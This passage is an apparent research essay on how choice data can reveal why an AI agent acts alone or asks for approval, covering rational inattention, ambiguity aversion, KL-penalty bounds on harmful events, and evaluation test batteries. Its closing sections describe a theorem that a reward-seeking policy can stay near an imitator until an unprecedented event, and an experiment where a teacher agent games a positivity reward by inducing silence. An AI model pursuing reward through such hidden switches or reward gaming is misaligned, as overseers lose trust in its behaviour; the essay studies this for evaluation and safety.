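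The first problem reflects a common simplification. Saito's *Preference for randomization* explains that a standard axiom, Reversal of Order, treats a lottery over bets as equivalent to a bet that pays their average in each state. But under ambiguity aversion, the lottery may hedge only before the draw.

Saito's 2014 model therefore includes a parameter δ, between 0 and 1, for the agent's belief that randomizing removes the ambiguity. The agent chooses the mixture that maximizes δ times its value with the draw hidden plus 1 − δ times its value with the draw seen. The main version uses max-min expected utility, and an online appendix extends it to variational preferences, which include multiplier preferences. At θ = 1, the coin toss on the unknown urn is worth 0.38 + 0.12·δ. In the trap example, under the same formula, the agent hedges only if δ is above about 0.57 and otherwise always asks.

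The parameter also affects what a test can detect. Saito shows that at δ = 1, an agent that may choose its own colour demands no premium for betting on the unknown urn, even though it is averse to ambiguity. An experimenter has to fix the colour to detect the aversion. An AI agent that can mix its actions freely may likewise look indifferent to ambiguity because it has already hedged.

*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) instead splits nature's move in two. Nature picks a set of possible beliefs, called a scenario, before the agent moves, and picks one belief from that set afterwards. Suppose the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on. Nature picks the lower or upper half of that range before the toss and the exact chance after it. A bet on either colour is worth 0.3 in the worst case. Tossing the coin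 raises this to 0.4, compared with 0.5 if nature had made its whole choice beforehand. For an AI agent, this could describe an attacker who chooses a target system in advance but adapts the details to what the agent does.

### An investor who can hedge and learn

Hansen, Miao and Xing (2024), in *Robust Inattentive Discrete Choice*, put costly learning and ambiguity aversion into one agent. The agent pays the information price λ, and nature may distort the agent's prior at the multiplier penalty θ, which they write as ξ. The agent maximizes, and nature minimizes,

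expected payoff − λ·(mutual information) + θ·KL(prior‖baseline prior).

Nature chooses one prior against the agent's whole policy, so it can't see the agent's random draw, and hedging can help. The solution is the rational-inattention softmax rule with nature's worst-case prior in place of the baseline prior.

One of their examples has three investments and two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
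|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Option 2 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, learning is impossible. An agent that trusts the even odds takes option 1. An agent that distrusts them can put a share p on option 1 and the rest on option 3, which gives an average of 5 − 5p in state 1 and 5 + 9p in state 2. The multiplier value is highest at p = θ·ln(1.8)/14. This agent therefore starts to mix when θ falls below 23.8 (Hansen and colleagues say about 25), and as θ approaches 0 it moves entirely to option 3, the safe option.

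At θ = 10, the mixture gives option 1 a 42% probability and is worth 5.41, while the best single option is worth 5. The random draw is therefore worth up to 0.41 to the agent, and being told the state would be worth up to about 4.5. If nature saw the draw, the agent would choose option 3 with probability 1.

Now let the agent learn at a price of λ = 10. Solving the model at three values of θ gives these choice probabilities:

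| θ | No learning | Learning, state 1 | Learning, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no ambiguity) | Option 1: 100% | Option 1: 71%, option 2: 29% | Option 1: 95%, option 2: 5% |
| 10 | Option 1: 42%, option 3: 58% | Option 1: 35%, option 2: 65% | Option 1: 81%, option 2: 19% |
| 1 | Option 1: 4%, option 3: 96% | Option 1: 17%, option 2: 83% | Option 1: 63%, option 2: 37% |

The agent no longer chooses the safe option, and its choice now depends on the state. Option 2 has the lowest average payoff, but it pays in state 1, where the agent can earn at most 7. Nature's worst-case prior gives that state more weight, so greater distrust makes the agent more likely to choose option 2. Ambiguity aversion does not lead to the safe choice here, though a judge might expect it to.

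Risk aversion has a different effect. Hansen and colleagues removed the ambiguity, kept λ at 10 and gradually increased the agent's risk aversion by making it value additional money less. The agent soon stopped choosing option 2, and with strong enough risk aversion it took only the safe option and learned nothing. Part of this is a stakes effect, because greater risk aversion shrinks the differences in utility while the penalty on information stays the same. When they capped information at 0.1 nats instead of penalizing it, the agent kept using option 1 even under stronger risk aversion.

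Distrust of the prior can also make an agent consider options it would otherwise ignore. In another example, one of three goods is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The probabilities that each is the valuable one are 50%, 35% and 15%. At λ = 1, an agent that trusts these probabilities never picks the third good. It starts to pick it once its distrust is strong enough that θ falls below about 1.5.

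This matters for the rationally inattentive agent that stopped checking for traps when only 10% of tasks contained one. With λ still at 1, applying the model to that case gives:

| θ | Acts alone, no trap | Acts alone, trap |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 48% |
| 1 | 96% | 5.6% |

The agent resumes checking once θ falls below about 18.5. Ambiguity aversion can therefore restore caution that the information-processing cost had removed, but it also leads the agent to make some unnecessary requests for approval.

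### Can choices reveal both parameters?

For the choice among goods, Hansen and colleagues set the payoff gap between a good and a bad choice as a fixed multiple of λ, so the solution depends on λ and θ only through θ/(λ + θ). They report a curve of (λ, θ) pairs that lead to identical choices, and they suggest that a lower attention cost can offset greater distrust of the prior. But moving along the curve multiplies λ, θ and the payoff gap by the same factor, which is only a change of units, so the curve does not show that one can offset the other.

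Choices made under fixed payoffs reveal λ. If one of two goods is better by 1 unit, and each is equally likely to be the better one, the agent picks correctly 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 62% at λ = 2, whatever θ is. Identifying θ is harder. In the investment example with learning, an agent at θ = 10 behaves exactly like one that trusts its prior and believes state 1 has a probability of 63%. Telling them apart requires changing the payoffs, which shifts a worst-case prior but not an ordinary belief.

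The distrust can also distort the results of standard tests of costly learning. *No improving action switches* (NIAS) requires that no other action would have a higher expected payoff than the one the agent takes. *No improving attention cycles* (NIAC) requires that the agent couldn't raise its total payoff by swapping what it learns between problems. Hansen and colleagues show that an agent with both parameters can pass or fail either test.

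In one of their failing cases, action a pays 2 in state 1, action b pays 0.2 in state 2, and both pay nothing otherwise. The states are equally likely, λ is 1 and θ is 0.5. The agent takes b in 18% of state-1 cases and 66% of state-2 cases. When it takes b, the chance of state 1 is 21%, so switching to a would earn 0.42 on average instead of 0.16, which violates NIAS. Halving both payoffs raises the share of state-1 cases in which the agent takes a from 82% to 96%, and the two sets of choices together violate NIAC. An analyst who assumed that the agent trusts the even odds would wrongly conclude that costly learning plays no part in its behaviour.

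### Do people randomize on purpose?

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries with known odds, and a random draw decided which choice counted for payment. In one part, the same questions were repeated far apart without warning. In another, each question appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Someone who answers A, A and B to the same question is in effect choosing a draw that gives A two thirds of the time.

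When questions were repeated far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on questions where neither option was obviously better, such as a choice between a lottery that paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 otherwise, and one that paid 16 or 94 with equal odds. At some point, 29% also paid a token, worth five cents, to have a computer flip a coin for them. In a follow-up with ten times the stakes, half of the participants still changed their answers when questions were repeated in a row.

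The researchers conclude that most of the randomness was deliberate, and many students mentioned hedging or diversification when asked. This conclusion depends on a student's tastes staying the same over three consecutive questions. The students also knew the odds, so any hedging was against doubt about which lottery was more attractive, not about the state of the world. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent randomness and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. The randomness was more common when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favored different lotteries.

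Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reaches a different conclusion, based on a study of 900 online participants. Participants first divided probability between two lotteries, and later between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had made. Someone who gave lottery A 70% because that mixture was ideal should put all the probability on the mixture in the second choice. If the 70% only reflected a wavering preference for A, they should put more than half on A.

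Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a strict preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted noisy choice. The test for noise is lenient, since random weights would pass it about half the time, but Adeney finds that participants passed it significantly more often. The result weakens the case that people who vary their answers want the variation for its own sake.

Experiments with unknown odds are closer to the hedge against nature. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys the field and describes a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which participants could take a risky option, an ambiguous one or an even gamble between the two. About half took the gamble. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports that participants did not fully understand the decision they faced. Explaining it further moved their choices towards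 what models of ambiguity aversion predict, which counts against the view that such aversion is only a mistake.

Paying for one randomly chosen question can itself act as a hedge. If a participant bets on red in one question and black in another, the random selection has the same effect as Raiffa's coin. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon and colleagues (2022) estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as one combined problem, while the other half considered each question separately. An evaluation that scores an agent on one randomly selected task could hide ambiguity aversion for the same reason.

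Almost all of this evidence concerns gains. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey mentions early results in which people who liked randomizing over gains disliked randomizing over losses. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people would want an agent to behave when a wrong draw could do serious harm.

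## Test the readings on choice data

A judge could not tell, even from thousands of recorded choices, whether a policy penalty is an information cost or protection against an adversary, because both readings predict the same policy for given U, π0 and β.

Choice data can show whether an agent holds back because learning is costly, because it is penalized for leaving a fixed default, or because it distrusts the odds.

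### Different agents with the same record

Three different agents would act alone equally often in the trap example, so repeating that one problem can't tell them apart. Half of its tasks contain a trap, and the rationally inattentive agent with λ = 1 acts alone in 98.6% of safe tasks and 15.2% of trapped ones. A KL-penalized agent that recognizes traps, has β = 1 and acts alone 56.9% of the time by default would produce the same percentages. So would a random-utility agent that recognizes traps, gets a fixed bonus of 0.28 units for acting alone, and adds an independent extreme-value error to each payoff.

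*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo et al., 2017) proves a general version of this result. It covers all models in which an agent adds random errors to its payoffs, including those where the errors for similar options are correlated. For any such model and any prior, the paper constructs an information cost under which a rationally inattentive agent makes the same choices. The two agents' payoffs differ by a fixed amount for each option. With the standard information cost, that amount is λ·log P0, where P0 is the option's average choice probability.

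Because P0 depends on the prior, the three agents stop matching when the prior changes. If only 10% of tasks contain traps, the rationally inattentive agent always acts alone, while the other two still ask in 84.8% of trapped tasks. A judge therefore has to vary some condition, such as the share of tasks with traps, to tell the agents apart.

Information costs can also look like tastes. In one of Fosgerau and colleagues' examples, five options have the same prospects before the agent learns anything, but learning about one option also helps the agent learn about the others in its group. The agent picks each option in a group of three 22.1% of the time and each option in a group of two 16.9% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the groups might conclude that the agent likes the three options it picks more often better than the other two.

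### Record the state as well as the choice

The tests below require data on how often the agent takes each action in each state. An evaluator who builds the tasks knows which ones contain traps, but ordinary usage logs rarely record this. If a log shows only that an agent acts alone 56.9% of the time, it could be the rationally inattentive agent, which acts alone in 15.2% of trapped tasks, or an agent that ignores the evidence and acts alone in 56.9% of them.

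Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, study what an analyst can infer about a decision maker's preferences without assuming anything about what the decision maker knew. In general, the analyst can only narrow the preferences to a range. Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to survey data on the 2017 British general election and found that several conclusions about voters' preferences depended on assuming that voters were fully informed or fully uninformed. In their simulations, a wrong assumption about information could lead to estimates far from the true preferences.

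### Does the agent act on what it knows?

If the data include the state, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state given the agent's action. The NIAS (no improving action switches) test uses these probabilities to check whether a different action would have had higher utility on average.

The table shows the test applied to two agents from the trap example, in which asking yields 0 and acting alone yields 4 without a trap and −2 with one.

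| | Costly learning (λ = 1) | Default of asking 99% of the time (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, no trap | 98.6% | 35.5% |
| Acts alone, trap | 15.2% | 0.14% |
| Chance of no trap when it asks | 1.6% | 39.2% |
| Average payoff if it had acted alone instead of asking | −1.90 | 0.35 |
| NIAS | Passes | Fails |

When the rationally inattentive agent asks, there is nearly always a trap, so acting alone would have been worse. The fixed-default agent asks in so many safe tasks that it would gain 0.35 units on average by replacing every request with acting alone. Both agents pass the other half of the test, because their average payoff is high when they act alone.

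A failure has several possible explanations. An agent that cannot investigate and always asks because it distrusts the odds also fails, since acting alone would yield 1 on average. Hansen and colleagues showed that an agent that both learns and distrusts its prior may pass or fail. The judge may also have the payoffs wrong. If, unknown to the judge, the reward model gives between 0.35 and 3.98 units for asking, the fixed-default agent's record passes.

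A stricter test is whether a single λ, the cost per nat of information, fits the whole record. Caplin and colleagues show that, for any two actions a rationally inattentive agent uses, the probability of a state given one action, divided by its probability given the other, equals exp(payoff difference/λ). For the agent with costly learning, the probability of no trap is 86.7% when it acts alone and 1.6% when it asks. The unrounded ratio is 54.6, or exp(4), and the payoff difference is 4, so λ is 1. Trapped tasks also give a λ of 1. For the fixed-default agent, safe tasks imply a λ of 4.3 and trapped tasks imply 0.39, so no single λ fits.

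### Does it learn more when learning pays more?

The no improving attention cycles (NIAC) test checks that the agent couldn't have earned more in total by swapping what it learned between problems with different payoffs.

Suppose an agent must say whether a task contains a trap, and the two answers are equally likely to be right. A correct answer earns 1 unit in some tasks and 10 in others.

| | Correct for 1 unit | Correct for 10 units | Total payoff, one task of each kind | Total after a swap | NIAC |
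|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 80% | 8.6 | 6.8 | Passes |
| Agent B | 80% | 60% | 6.8 | 8.6 | Fails |

No information cost can explain agent B's choices. At the low reward, it chose the more accurate check for a gain of 0.2 units, so the extra accuracy must cost at most 0.2. At the high reward, it gave up a gain of 2 units to avoid the same check, so the extra accuracy must cost at least 2. Agent A's choices are consistent and imply a cost between 0.2 and 2 units.

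Agent A's record also rules out a fixed cap on information, under which its accuracy would not depend on the reward.

Dean and Neligh ran both tests on 52 participants in New York. Each screen showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and participants had as long as they liked to decide which. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, and each participant answered 50 questions at each level. Because participants were paid in chances of a prize, their attitudes to money could not distort the results.

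Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Eighty-one percent of participants significantly violated neither condition, 17% violated only NIAC, and 2% violated only NIAS. Some information cost can therefore account for most participants' choices, and the increase in accuracy rules out a fixed cap.

A fixed λ fits much less well. In this design, the log-odds of a correct answer should equal the reward divided by λ. The average accuracies imply a λ of about 7 percentage points of winning chance per nat at the lowest reward and about 86 at the highest. If the lower value applied throughout, participants would have made about one mistake in 700,000 answers at the highest reward instead of one in four.

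Averaging over people with different prices could produce this pattern, so the individual results matter. Of the 221 comparisons Dean and Neligh made within individuals, 66 showed accuracy rising significantly more slowly than a fixed price predicts, and 8 showed it rising significantly faster.

Dean and Neligh counted an individual participant as passing unless the data showed a clear violation. With 50 trials at each reward, a standard comparison would miss a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% about four times in ten. For the pooled data, they counted a condition as met only if the result was significantly in the direction the condition requires. This stricter rule is better for safety claims, because under the lenient rule an evaluator could help an agent pass by running fewer trials.

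### Change how common traps are

NIAC doesn't restrict how choices change with the prior, because the cost of a given check may depend on what the agent already believes. But if the cost is mutual information, the chance of a trap when the agent acts alone should stay the same no matter how common traps are, as long as the agent continues to check. Dean and Neligh call this property *locally invariant posteriors*.

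| Tasks with traps | Costly learning: acts alone, no trap / trap | Trap rate when it acts alone | Fixed default: acts alone, no trap / trap | Trap rate when it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.6% / 35.7% | 13.3% | 35.5% / 0.14% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 98.6% / 15.2% | 13.3% | 35.5% / 0.14% | 0.38% |
| 80% | 93.8% / 3.6% | 13.3% | 35.5% / 0.14% | 1.5% |

When the share of trapped tasks changes, the agent with costly learning adjusts its behaviour so that 13.3% of the tasks it handles alone still contain traps. The fixed-default agent keeps the same behaviour in each state, so the trap rate among the tasks it handles alone rises with the overall share. The test can therefore distinguish the agents by whether this trap rate or the behaviour in each state stays constant.

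Dean and Neligh tried this with 54 participants, who earned 10 dollars for correctly saying whether 47 or 53 balls were red. The researchers raised the probability that 47 were red from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. At 85%, someone who gave the less likely answer as readily as before could easily violate NIAS, yet only 11% of participants violated it significantly. At the other levels, 2% or less did.

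The stronger prediction had mixed support. Among participants who should have kept checking according to the theory, these conditional chances changed significantly in only one of six comparisons, even at a lenient 10% level. Other participants had been so inaccurate at even odds that the theory predicted they would stop checking and always give the likelier answer. Only 27% to 35% of them did so, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept checking.

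### Add an option, or take one away

Matějka and McKay showed that costly learning can lead an agent to choose an old option more often after a new one joins the menu. This can't happen under random utility. It also can't happen if a fixed default keeps the old options' relative weights, or if the agent always receives the same information.

Dean and Neligh tested this prediction with 28 participants, who chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a second option worth slightly less in one state and slightly more in the other. For one group, the second option paid 40 points in the first state and 55 in the second. Adding a third option that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second gave participants a reason to find out the state. In the second state, the share who chose the second option rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. Individually, 39% of participants showed a significant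 increase.

Ellis (2017), in *Foundations for Optimal Inattention*, derives tests based on removing options. His agents learn by sorting states into groups, without randomness, and six axioms characterize their choices. Under the most important axiom, removing an option the agent never chooses in any state should not change its choices.

Ellis illustrates this with a doctor who can, with effort, find out which of three drugs is best for a patient. Some patients' insurance covers all three, but other patients' insurance doesn't cover drug P.

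| Drugs covered | G is best | M is best | P is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, M and P | Prescribes M | Prescribes M | Prescribes P |
| G and M | Prescribes G | Prescribes M | Prescribes M |

When G is best, the doctor prescribes M if all three drugs are available but G if P is unavailable. This apparent inconsistency may arise because she has time for only one test. With three drugs she tests whether P is best, and without P she tests whether G is best.

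A second doctor always prescribes M when all three drugs are available, but otherwise follows the bottom row. She fails the test because she never prescribes P, yet changes her choice when it is removed. In the first column, she could have done better by prescribing G from the full list as well. The evaluator can delete a tool that an AI agent never uses and see whether the agent's other behaviour changes. A change would suggest that the menu's wording affects the agent in ways that optimal learning doesn't explain.

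### Let a coin choose the menu

Costly learning and ambiguity aversion make opposite predictions about menus drawn at random. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent with λ = 1 faces the usual trap task or receives 1.39 units, which is what the task is worth to it. The agent must finish checking before the coin lands.

What the agent learns will be useless half of the time. This has the same effect on its checking as doubling λ, so it checks less carefully and would act alone in 47.7% of trapped tasks instead of 15.2%. The arrangement is worth 1.25 units to the agent, but if the agent knew the coin's outcome in advance, it would be worth 1.39 whichever way the coin landed. So the agent would give up as much as 0.14 units to avoid the coin.

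This is because, for any fixed way of learning, the agent's value is a weighted average of what it would get from each menu. If it knew the menu, it could choose the best way of learning for that menu, so the coin can't make it better off. De Oliveira and co-authors study inattention through such choices between menus, and Ellis describes their work as complementary to his own.

This particular coin would not affect a capped agent, which would use its full allowance of information on the trap task whether or not the task might be cancelled. Ellis proves a corresponding result. In his model, agents with a fixed limit on attention satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, which concerns mixtures of this sort, when one of the two menus contains a single option. Agents with an attention cost may violate it.

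For ambiguity aversion, David Schmeidler proposed an axiom with the opposite implication. If an agent considers two bets equally good, it should like a state-by-state average of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in the earlier unknown urn is worth more than betting on either colour directly, when nature's choice cannot depend on how the coin lands.

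An agent with a policy penalty resembles the costly learner here, on either reading of the penalty. Suppose it has an even default over two actions and β = 1, and a coin flip decides which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Its value is 0.62 if it knows the result before choosing its policy, and 0.50 if it must commit beforehand. The coin test can therefore detect distrust of the odds, but it cannot distinguish a policy penalty that represents a cost from one that represents an adversary.

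### Offer bets on both sides

An agent that asks for approval too often may believe that traps are common. An evaluator can separate this belief from ambiguity aversion by offering two Ellsberg-style bets. One pays 1 unit if the next task contains a trap, and the other pays 1 unit if it does not. The agent must not be able to inspect the task first, or costly learning would affect its answer.

An agent that believes 73% of tasks contain traps values a bet that a task contains a trap at 0.73 and the opposite bet at 0.27, which add up to 1. An ambiguity-averse agent with an even baseline and θ = 1 values each bet at 0.38, for a total of 0.76. No ordinary belief can produce a total below 1, because exactly one of the bets must pay. The same bets would also distinguish Hansen and colleagues' distrustful investor from one who trusts uneven odds.

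As in Saito's model, the evaluator must fix which side each bet is on, so that the agent cannot hedge.

### Estimate the price of information from choices

If an agent passes these tests, the next step is to estimate its price of information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows how to estimate it when people are unsure how well an option suits them and the analyst cannot see what they learn. The method needs one factor that changes the payoff and another that changes how hard it is to learn, without affecting the rest of the payoff.

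Wang applies it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. A worker who sees an offer to transcribe a five-minute recording doesn't know how hard the accent will be to understand. The wage changes the payoff, and a better description makes the task easier to judge.

For descriptions of a given quality, the share of workers who accept rises with the wage. Wang treats this curve as the distribution of a hidden threshold, much like the lowest wage a worker would accept. The price of information can be inferred from the threshold's average, spread and other summary measures. Comparing descriptions of different quality can separate that price from variation in workers' tastes.

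The estimated price was close to zero when descriptions stated both what the work was and how much of it there was. The model then predicts what would happen at other prices:

| Price of information | Average probability of taking a task | Response to wages (elasticity) |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Halved | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

Workers who can't tell whether a task suits them mostly turn it down, so they accept more tasks when information is easier to get. These are predictions from the fitted model, and nobody has tested them by making information easier to get.

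An evaluator can vary the same two factors for an AI agent by changing the reward for acting alone and the clarity of the files it must inspect. If clearer files also make the task itself easier or more valuable, the estimated information-processing cost will partly reflect the change in payoff.

### A test battery for an AI agent

The table gives predictions in four of these tests for an agent with costly learning (λ = 1), an agent that asks 99% of the time by default (β = 1), and an agent that can't investigate and distrusts the odds (θ = 3). The last agent values each action under the worst belief for that action, so it cannot hedge. Traps start at 50% of tasks except in the third test.

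| Change | Costly learning | Fixed default | Distrust of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the share of traps from 50% to 80% | Acts alone in 3.6% of trapped tasks, down from 15.2% | No change within safe or trapped tasks | Still always asks |
| Let a coin cancel half the tasks after the agent has chosen its policy | Acts alone in 47.7% of trapped tasks, up from 15.2% | Acts alone in 6.9% of safe tasks, down from 35.5% | Always acts alone, having always asked before |
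| With 10% traps, add an action that gains 10 units without a trap and loses 10 with one | Asks in over 99.9% of trapped tasks, up from 0% | Does not ask more often if the default keeps its old odds | Still always acts alone |
| Offer a 4-unit bet on a trap and another on no trap | Values each like a 50% chance | Treats them like bets with known even odds | Values each like a 34% chance |

The other side of the coin gives a flat payment, which halves the expected stakes. The prediction for the fixed-default agent assumes that the penalty also applies to cancelled tasks. The prediction for the agent that distrusts the odds assumes that nature cannot see the coin.

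Combining the tests matters more than any one result. For example, an agent that always asks would look the same in the first test whether it distrusted the odds or followed a rule. The battery should also include the earlier checks on stakes and duplicate actions, each with a fresh set of tasks.

To compare two choice rates p and q, the number of independent trials needed in each condition is roughly

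n = 7.85·[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. The betting row needs fewer trials because it compares one rate with a fixed 50%.

| Test | Main confound | Difference to detect | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traps | The agent doesn't believe the stated share | 15.2% against 3.6% | 96 trapped tasks |
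| Coin | The agent overlooks the coin | 15.2% against 47.7% | 28 trapped tasks |
| Added option | Its description draws attention to traps | 28.3% against 55.6%, as in Dean and Neligh | 48 tasks in the relevant state |
| Opposite bets | The agent recognizes Ellsberg's puzzle and repeats a familiar answer | Prefers known odds 60% of the time instead of 50% | 194 choices for each bet |

Smaller effects take far more trials to detect. In the first example of an agent that usually asks, doubling the stakes raises the rate of acting alone from 2.7% to 6.9%. Detecting that increase takes about 390 trials per condition. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,560 trials per condition.

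These numbers assume independent trials, so each trial with a language model should start a new conversation, and the tasks should differ in more than their wording. If the model makes its decision in a single token, the evaluator can read that token's probability instead of sampling many answers. This removes the sampling noise, but the evaluator still needs many different tasks to measure how much the probability varies between them.

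The predictions also assume that the agent optimizes again after each change. As with the stakes test, the evaluator therefore has to retrain the model under each condition, from the same default and with the same penalty coefficient, because editing the prompt is not enough.

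## Check what the default itself allows

The tests on choice data hold the default fixed to identify what keeps the agent near it. Anyone judging the agent's caution also needs to know how the default behaves. If the default deletes a user's files without asking in 30% of clean-up tasks, an agent with zero divergence from it does the same. Both readings measure caution relative to the default, so neither is evidence that the default is safe.

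The penalty can even preserve bad behaviour from the default. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near convergence, a KL penalty forces a trade-off between the agent's objective and the probability of bad outputs. One set of experiments in the paper uses a penalty coefficient of 10. If the default produces bad outputs 1% of the time and their reward is 1 unit lower, the softmax rule with that coefficient reduces their probability only to 0.91%.

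### A ceiling on the harmful event

The check has three steps:

1. Name the harmful event precisely enough to recognize it in a transcript, such as "the agent deletes files without asking".
2. Estimate its probability p under the default, in the situations where the agent will work.
3. Measure the divergence K between the trained policy and the default, and work out the highest probability q that K permits.

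The third step follows from the chain rule, as with duplicate actions. If we sort all responses by whether the event happens, any divergence within the two groups only adds to the total, so

K = KL(π‖π0) ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which sorting outcomes into coarser categories can never increase the divergence between two distributions. The right-hand side grows as q rises above p, so K puts a ceiling on q:

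| Probability under the default | K = 0.1 nats | K = 1 nat | K = 5 nats | K = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

The ceiling holds for any reward, whether or not training reached its optimum. KL alone cannot give a lower ceiling, because some policy with that KL always reaches it. For example, the agent that usually asks reaches it, since raising acting alone from 1% to 2.7% takes all of its 0.0097 nats. Whether an agent gets near the ceiling depends on whether its reward favours the event.

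The ceiling on q depends mainly on the logarithm of the default's probability p, since q can be at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p). With K at 5 nats, making the default a thousand times safer therefore lowers the ceiling only from 80% to 41%.

This makes the second step hard. If a judge draws n responses from the default and none contains the event, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Keeping q under 10% at 1 nat requires p to be below about 1 in 570,000, which takes about 1.7 million samples without the event to establish. At 10 nats, p would have to be below about 1 in 10^45, which no feasible number of samples could establish, so the judge has to test the trained model directly.

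K must also be measured in the right situations, because an average of 0.1 nats across all prompts could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others.

### Small divergences per token

The earlier example of 0.01 nats per token came to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that total, the ceiling for a 1-in-1,000 event is 100%. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task reaches the same total at 0.0001 nats per token.

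The effect of a given number of nats depends on how the agent distributes them across decisions. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 separate decisions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm under the default. Spreading 10 nats evenly over them can raise the expected number of harmful events from 1 to about 8. Concentrating the 10 nats on a single decision can make harm there certain.

Trained language models do concentrate their changes from the base model at certain token positions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that the divergence from the base model is largest near the start of a response and falls sharply afterwards. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on checked mathematical answers. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative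 of KL that never exceeds log 2. One version differs noticeably from the base model at fewer than 2% of token positions, the other at fewer than 17%.

Those few positions account for nearly all of the improvement. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the less altered version answered 26% correctly and the base model 8%. When the researchers replaced about 29 tokens in each of the less altered version's responses with the base model's choices, accuracy fell to the base level. When they inserted about 38 of that version's tokens into each of the base model's responses, accuracy rose above 25%. For the more altered version, the same two tests took 173 and 280 swaps, respectively.

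These measurements are of accuracy, not harm, but a harmful change could be just as concentrated. They also show that a low average divergence from the base model does not prove restraint, since the more altered version had no KL penalty and still stayed close to the base model at most positions. Where it did change, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. A judge should therefore look at the default's second and third choices at the points where the agent decides what to do.

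### A default that is unsure

The default of a language model is usually an imitator, trained to predict what people write. Even if people would never take a certain harmful action, the imitator may not have had enough training data to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit this uncertainty.

They start from the fact that two policies can each be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose people always ask before acting in some unfamiliar situation. The imitator has no data on that situation and gives asking a probability of 99%. The divergence of the people's policy from the imitator's is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks accurate. An agent that acts alone half the time diverges from the imitator by 1.6 nats, but its divergence from the people's policy is infinite because people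 never act alone there.

More data might seem to solve this. Their main theorem suggests otherwise, for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and add a clause by which they start pursuing maximum reward once some event E happens.
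2. If E has never happened before, both versions predicted all past data equally well. Their relative weight depends only on how much longer the clause makes the program.
3. If the clause takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a share of about 2^−Δ once E happens.
4. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour for at most about Δ·log 2 nats in total, however long it goes on. For 20 extra bits, that is 13.9 nats.

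The agent can follow the default exactly until E occurs, which uses none of its divergence budget. The limit in step 4 also has no term for the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

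The theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody can compute and that real language models only resemble. It proves that a reward-seeking policy exists within a small divergence from the imitator, but not that training will find it. Such a policy does harm only if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume.

### The teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, served as the default and also played the student. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, so the researchers capped the divergence over the whole conversation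 instead.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its nats early to establish the silence, which the default then continued almost by itself. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not force the silence, but it used nearly all of them trying and had some success.

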